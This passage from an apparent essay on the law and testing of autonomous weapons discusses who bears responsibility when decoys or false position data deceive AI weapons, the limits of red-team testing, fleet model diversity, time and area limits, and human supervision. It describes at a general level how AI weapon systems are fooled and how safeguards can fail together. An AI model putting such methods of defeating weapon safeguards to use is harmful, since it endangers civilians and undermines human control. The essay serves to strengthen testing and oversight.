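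A lawful countermeasure can still endanger civilians. Normally, the side that launches a weapon must take precautions to spare them. In *Is Wearing These Sunglasses an Attack?* (2024), the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik proposes that when a countermeasure changes what an AI weapon does, this responsibility should in some cases pass to whoever used the countermeasure, depending on what harm was foreseeable.

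The proposal is easiest to accept when the deceiver in effect chooses what the weapon hits. If an army feeds a missile a false position and knows that this will send it into a village, the army has done something very similar to firing at the village. A soldier who wears a confusing pattern and makes a drone lose track has not chosen a new victim, and may have no idea where the drone will go. Most real cases probably lie somewhere in between. The British crews who fired chaff in 1982 wanted the missiles to miss and had little time to think about where they would go next. (Atlantic Conveyor was carrying military helicopters, so it was probably a lawful target anyway.)

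If responsibility depends on what an army could foresee, a technically skilled army might bear more responsibility than an unskilled one for the same trick, because it can predict more. The skilled army would also have a reason not to study the side effects of its countermeasures. A rule based on what a reasonable commander should have found out would reduce this incentive.

The treaty requires armies to take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, including deceptions, whether or not they count as attacks. A dummy launcher beside an occupied apartment block may draw a real missile, and the army could usually have put it in an empty field instead.

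The weapon's owner cannot blame the deceiver for every bad result either. Once a red team has shown that a common decoy makes a weapon turn towards nearby houses, its owner can foresee that harm and must take account of it when planning attacks. Some officials may therefore prefer not to run the test, but military lawyers need the results. Lena Trabucco, writing for the Hoover Institution, describes these lawyers as part of human control over autonomous weapons because they evaluate whether a weapon can comply with the law. Trabucco also notes that algorithms are much harder to verify than chemical stockpiles, which inspectors can count. A lawyer who cannot read a trained model's rules has to rely heavily on how the model behaved in tests.

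### Can a red team think of everything?

One objection to any coverage list is that enemies will do something that isn't on it. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022), from the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO), similarly states that testing every operating condition is impossible, and recommends continued monitoring after a weapon enters service.

The number of combinations is a large part of the problem, since 20 conditions that can each be on or off produce more than a million. The manual recommends combinatorial testing, which can cover every possible pair of settings for those 20 conditions in as few as eight well-chosen tests. But those tests will miss many failures that need three or four conditions at once, as the loss of the Tornado did. They also cover only conditions that somebody has listed, so they can miss tactics that the testers did not foresee, as ancient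 elephant trainers probably did not foresee burning pigs.

Passing many tests is better evidence that a weapon will rarely fail by chance than that it will withstand an enemy. If 300 independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate in similar situations is probably below 1%, but an enemy will look for situations unlike those tested. The Go program KataGo had won a vast number of games before anyone found its weakness.

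This objection rules out certifying a weapon as impossible to fool. It is a much weaker argument against using red-teaming to find flaws that an enemy could find just as easily. It also gives testers a reason to spend part of their time assuming that an unknown trick has already worked and measuring how much harm follows. Owners have three main ways to limit that harm.

Using several models makes a fleet less likely to fail all at once. Suppose an opponent has a 20% chance each month of finding a flaw in a given model. A fleet with a single model then has a 20% chance of failing completely. If the fleet is divided equally among four models with unrelated flaws, and the opponent puts as much effort into each as it would into a single model, the chance that at least one fails rises to 59%, but the chance that all four fail is only 0.16%. On average a fifth of the fleet fails in both cases,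 so varied models make failures more frequent but smaller, a trade most commanders would accept.

However, if a flaw in any one of the four models can be exploited in all of them, the fleet has a 59% chance of failing completely, and the owner would be better off with one model. The Go experiments suggest this could happen, because changing the type of network did not remove KataGo's weakness. The red team should therefore try every exploit it finds on all the models, including the switchable ones that Feldman and colleagues propose, before the owner relies on variety.

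Limits on a weapon's operating area and time work even against tricks nobody has imagined, provided that the weapon stays within them. An area limit depends on accurate position data, so a false position could take the weapon outside the area while its software places it inside. A time limit needs only a reliable clock. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and must disarm after 10 minutes can travel about 17 kilometres, which puts a circle of roughly 870 square kilometres within its reach. Cutting the limit to two minutes reduces the circle to about 35 square kilometres, 25 times less, but also leaves the weapon much less time to search.

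Red-teaming should cover human supervision because people can notice that something is wrong without knowing what caused it. Feldman and colleagues point out that a creative solution found by one operator can spread to others, so a warning about a new decoy could reach a whole force before developers have retrained any systems.

Testers should measure how well supervisors catch wrong attacks, since Hawley warns that people become less alert when they watch a machine that is nearly always right. A trial in which half the attacks are wrong would keep supervisors alert and give too favourable a result. Wrong attacks should be about as rare in the trial as the owner expects them to be in war, though this makes the trial long. If one attack in 500 is wrong, supervisors would have to watch about 5,000 attacks to see ten wrong ones.

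The red team also needs to attack these protections together. Jamming can cut off the supervisor while a false position defeats the area limit. Every model in a varied fleet may also use the same navigation receiver. A simple onboard timer that neither the radio link nor the satellite signal can reset would still work.
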